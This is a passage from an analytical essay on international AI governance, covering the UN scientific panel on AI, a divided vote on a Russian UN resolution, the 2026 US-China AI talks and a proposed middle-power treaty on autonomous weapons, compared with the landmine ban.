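The subject of the summit statements changed as more governments signed them. At Bletchley Park, governments recognised that advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul they planned to work out when a model's risks would be severe enough to need special measures. The Paris and New Delhi statements put more weight on access to AI, development and energy use. A poor country has more reason to sign a promise of access than a warning about models it doesn't develop. The United States may also have found the voluntary New Delhi text easy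 to accept because it created no new authority over American companies.

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement while its companies led the field, and about 60 countries signed without it. Britain also refused, saying among other things that the text didn't adequately address national security. A year later, both signed a statement in New Delhi. The content of the statements and the views of the governments then in office explain this sequence better than the size of the lead does.

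### The UN panel and a Russian resolution

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is meant to summarise evidence about AI's effects, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The dialogue gives every government a place to discuss that evidence. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, as Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports.

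China has taken the opposite position. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where China launched its own organisation for AI cooperation, the chair's statement endorsed the panel and the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026). It also called for helping developing countries build AI capacity and for mutual recognition of standards. China may have been seeking influence by supporting bodies that the United States opposes, which it could do without having the best models.

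Russia is an even clearer case. None of its companies develops models near the frontier, but in November 2026 a UN committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and development. This time the United States and its allies voted together but lost, with the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and New Zealand all objecting.

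The result doesn't mean that 79 countries follow Russia. Mexico voted in favour but wanted other governments to respect the panel's and dialogue's existing mandates. Zambia abstained because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the second dialogue. Canada said its objections, and those of Australia and New Zealand, were mainly procedural. The resolution also required little of anyone, and governments find it much easier to vote for such a text than to change how they use AI. Even so, the democracies failed to win a majority despite their lead in frontier AI, and Russia got one without such a lead.

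### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Anthropic also argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. Trump and Xi Jinping met several times in 2026, so there is now some evidence to compare with this claim.

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House didn't formally announce the dialogue at first, though Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. In early September, officials were preparing to discuss AI safety risks in the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September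 AI safety dialogue* (2026).

After a three-day summit in Washington that month, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. If an AI agent in one country attacked a power grid in the other, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Both sides benefit from avoiding mistaken retaliation, so the agreement doesn't depend on either having leverage over the other.

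Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The word "major" matters because a drone that chooses a single target without human approval might not count as a major operation.

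According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said the United States and China agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement Bessent described. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Geneva conference ended without a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

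It's hard to find a Chinese concession in any of this. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the chair's statement in Shanghai in July had called for AI to remain under human control. American policy already required human judgment over the use of force. In Shenzhen, both leaders seem to have repeated positions they already held, and no one has published a new limit on Chinese surveillance, weapons or exports.

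Bessent saw the lead mainly as protection. He said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition wouldn't affect the agreement on human involvement. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy. If Chinese companies are choosing not to buy available American chips, offering to sell them more gives American negotiators less leverage.

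Fear of what AI could do explains the talks at least as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued in May that concern about the most extreme risks was now shared by the United States and China. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had found the results similar to his company's. Carnegie rejected any deal in which the United States would relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but it saw an opportunity for talks about risks that both countries recognised.

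American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, when the United States also had a lead, and the talks stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that new talks pair senior officials with technical experts, cover only shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls. This plan makes sense if the countries cooperate because of common risks, but much less sense if the United States is supposed to use its chips as leverage. The 2024 talks are only a rough comparison, though, because much else changed between 2024 and 2026, including the American president.

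The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Claude Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun facing opponents still sharpening swords. A Chinese official who had the same reaction might want talks because AI was dangerous, because the Americans had it first, or both. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say Washington asked for the talks because Beijing was gaining partners. Each side can present the same meeting as proof of its own strength. Published terms that burdened one country much more than the other would be better evidence of leverage.

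### Why countries join

Access to technology attracts partners. In November 2026, India and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology under the American-led Pax Silica initiative (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). India often avoids formal alignment with Washington, so its signature is some of the best evidence that the American position in chips and AI can widen a coalition. But the declaration aims to prevent unauthorized transfer or misuse of the technology, which mostly protects the lead. It doesn't commit the signatories to democratic limits on how their own governments use AI. No EU country signed, and Euronews had reported European opposition a few days earlier (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

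In Shanghai, Xi presented China as the main advocate of open-source AI, according to Quartz (2026). For a government with few AI specialists, a free model and the training Xi promised may be worth more than a subscription to a better model. But China could lose some of this appeal if it limits foreign access to its most capable models, as its authorities have discussed.

Some governments join coalitions because they don't want to depend on any leader. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said countries had backed Russia's resolution because they wanted to build their digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru (2026). Chumakov had an obvious interest in this explanation. But Cuba also argued during the debate that developing countries should help set the rules for AI, and European governments worry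 about dependence too. If this motive is common, a bigger American lead could push some countries away, the reverse of what Anthropic expects.

Shared risk gives even distant governments a reason to take part. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 delegations raised AI in the UN's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights. Many spoke of both its benefits and its dangers, so the figure reflects attention to AI more than fear of it.

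These motives lead to different predictions. A country that wants technology should join whichever group offers it, and possibly several. One that fears dependence should prefer the UN, where the leading states have only one vote each. One that fears accidents should support safety rules no matter who proposes them. Brazil signed the treaty for China's AI organisation in July and proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons with Austria, Belgium and Ireland in November. These choices suggest that it looks for partners issue by issue rather than out of loyalty to either leading state.

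### The case for middle powers

Middle powers are countries that have diplomatic or economic weight but less military strength than the United States or China. Most have no frontier AI company. They have already hosted the summits on military and civilian AI, led the UN resolutions on AI weapons and run the Hiroshima process.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, most of them American.

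A coalition of this kind has some advantages over one built on an American lead. It doesn't collapse when one government changes its policy, as the UN votes of 2025 showed. The United States and China can both sign a text from India or Britain without appearing to give in to each other. Middle powers can write a stronger agreement among themselves first, then try to persuade others to join.

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the usual precedent for setting norms without the major military powers. In 1996, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now also hosts talks on autonomous weapons, produced only restrictions on mines because the consensus rule let military powers block a ban. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a treaty in December 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, China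 and Russia never did, but the treaty made using mines politically damaging even for some countries outside it, and the United States largely stopped using them.

Countries may leave an arms treaty when they feel threatened. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, so that they could use mines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure, and compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can count stored mines, but a software update could allow a drone to attack without the human approval it previously required.

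Middle powers also depend on the countries they want to restrain. Many buy American weapons, chips and cloud services, and South Korea and Poland rely on American troops. They have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. But using it against the United States would be risky, and no group of middle powers has agreed to do so over a norm for AI.

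Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador in Geneva, complained after the November talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", Associated Press reports. The seven countries that proposed negotiations could act before 2028 by taking a treaty to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, or by negotiating one on their own, as Canada did. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and those with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out at first. But its members could refuse to buy those weapons or supply parts for them, which would give the United States, China and Russia a practical reason to care about a treaty they hadn't signed.
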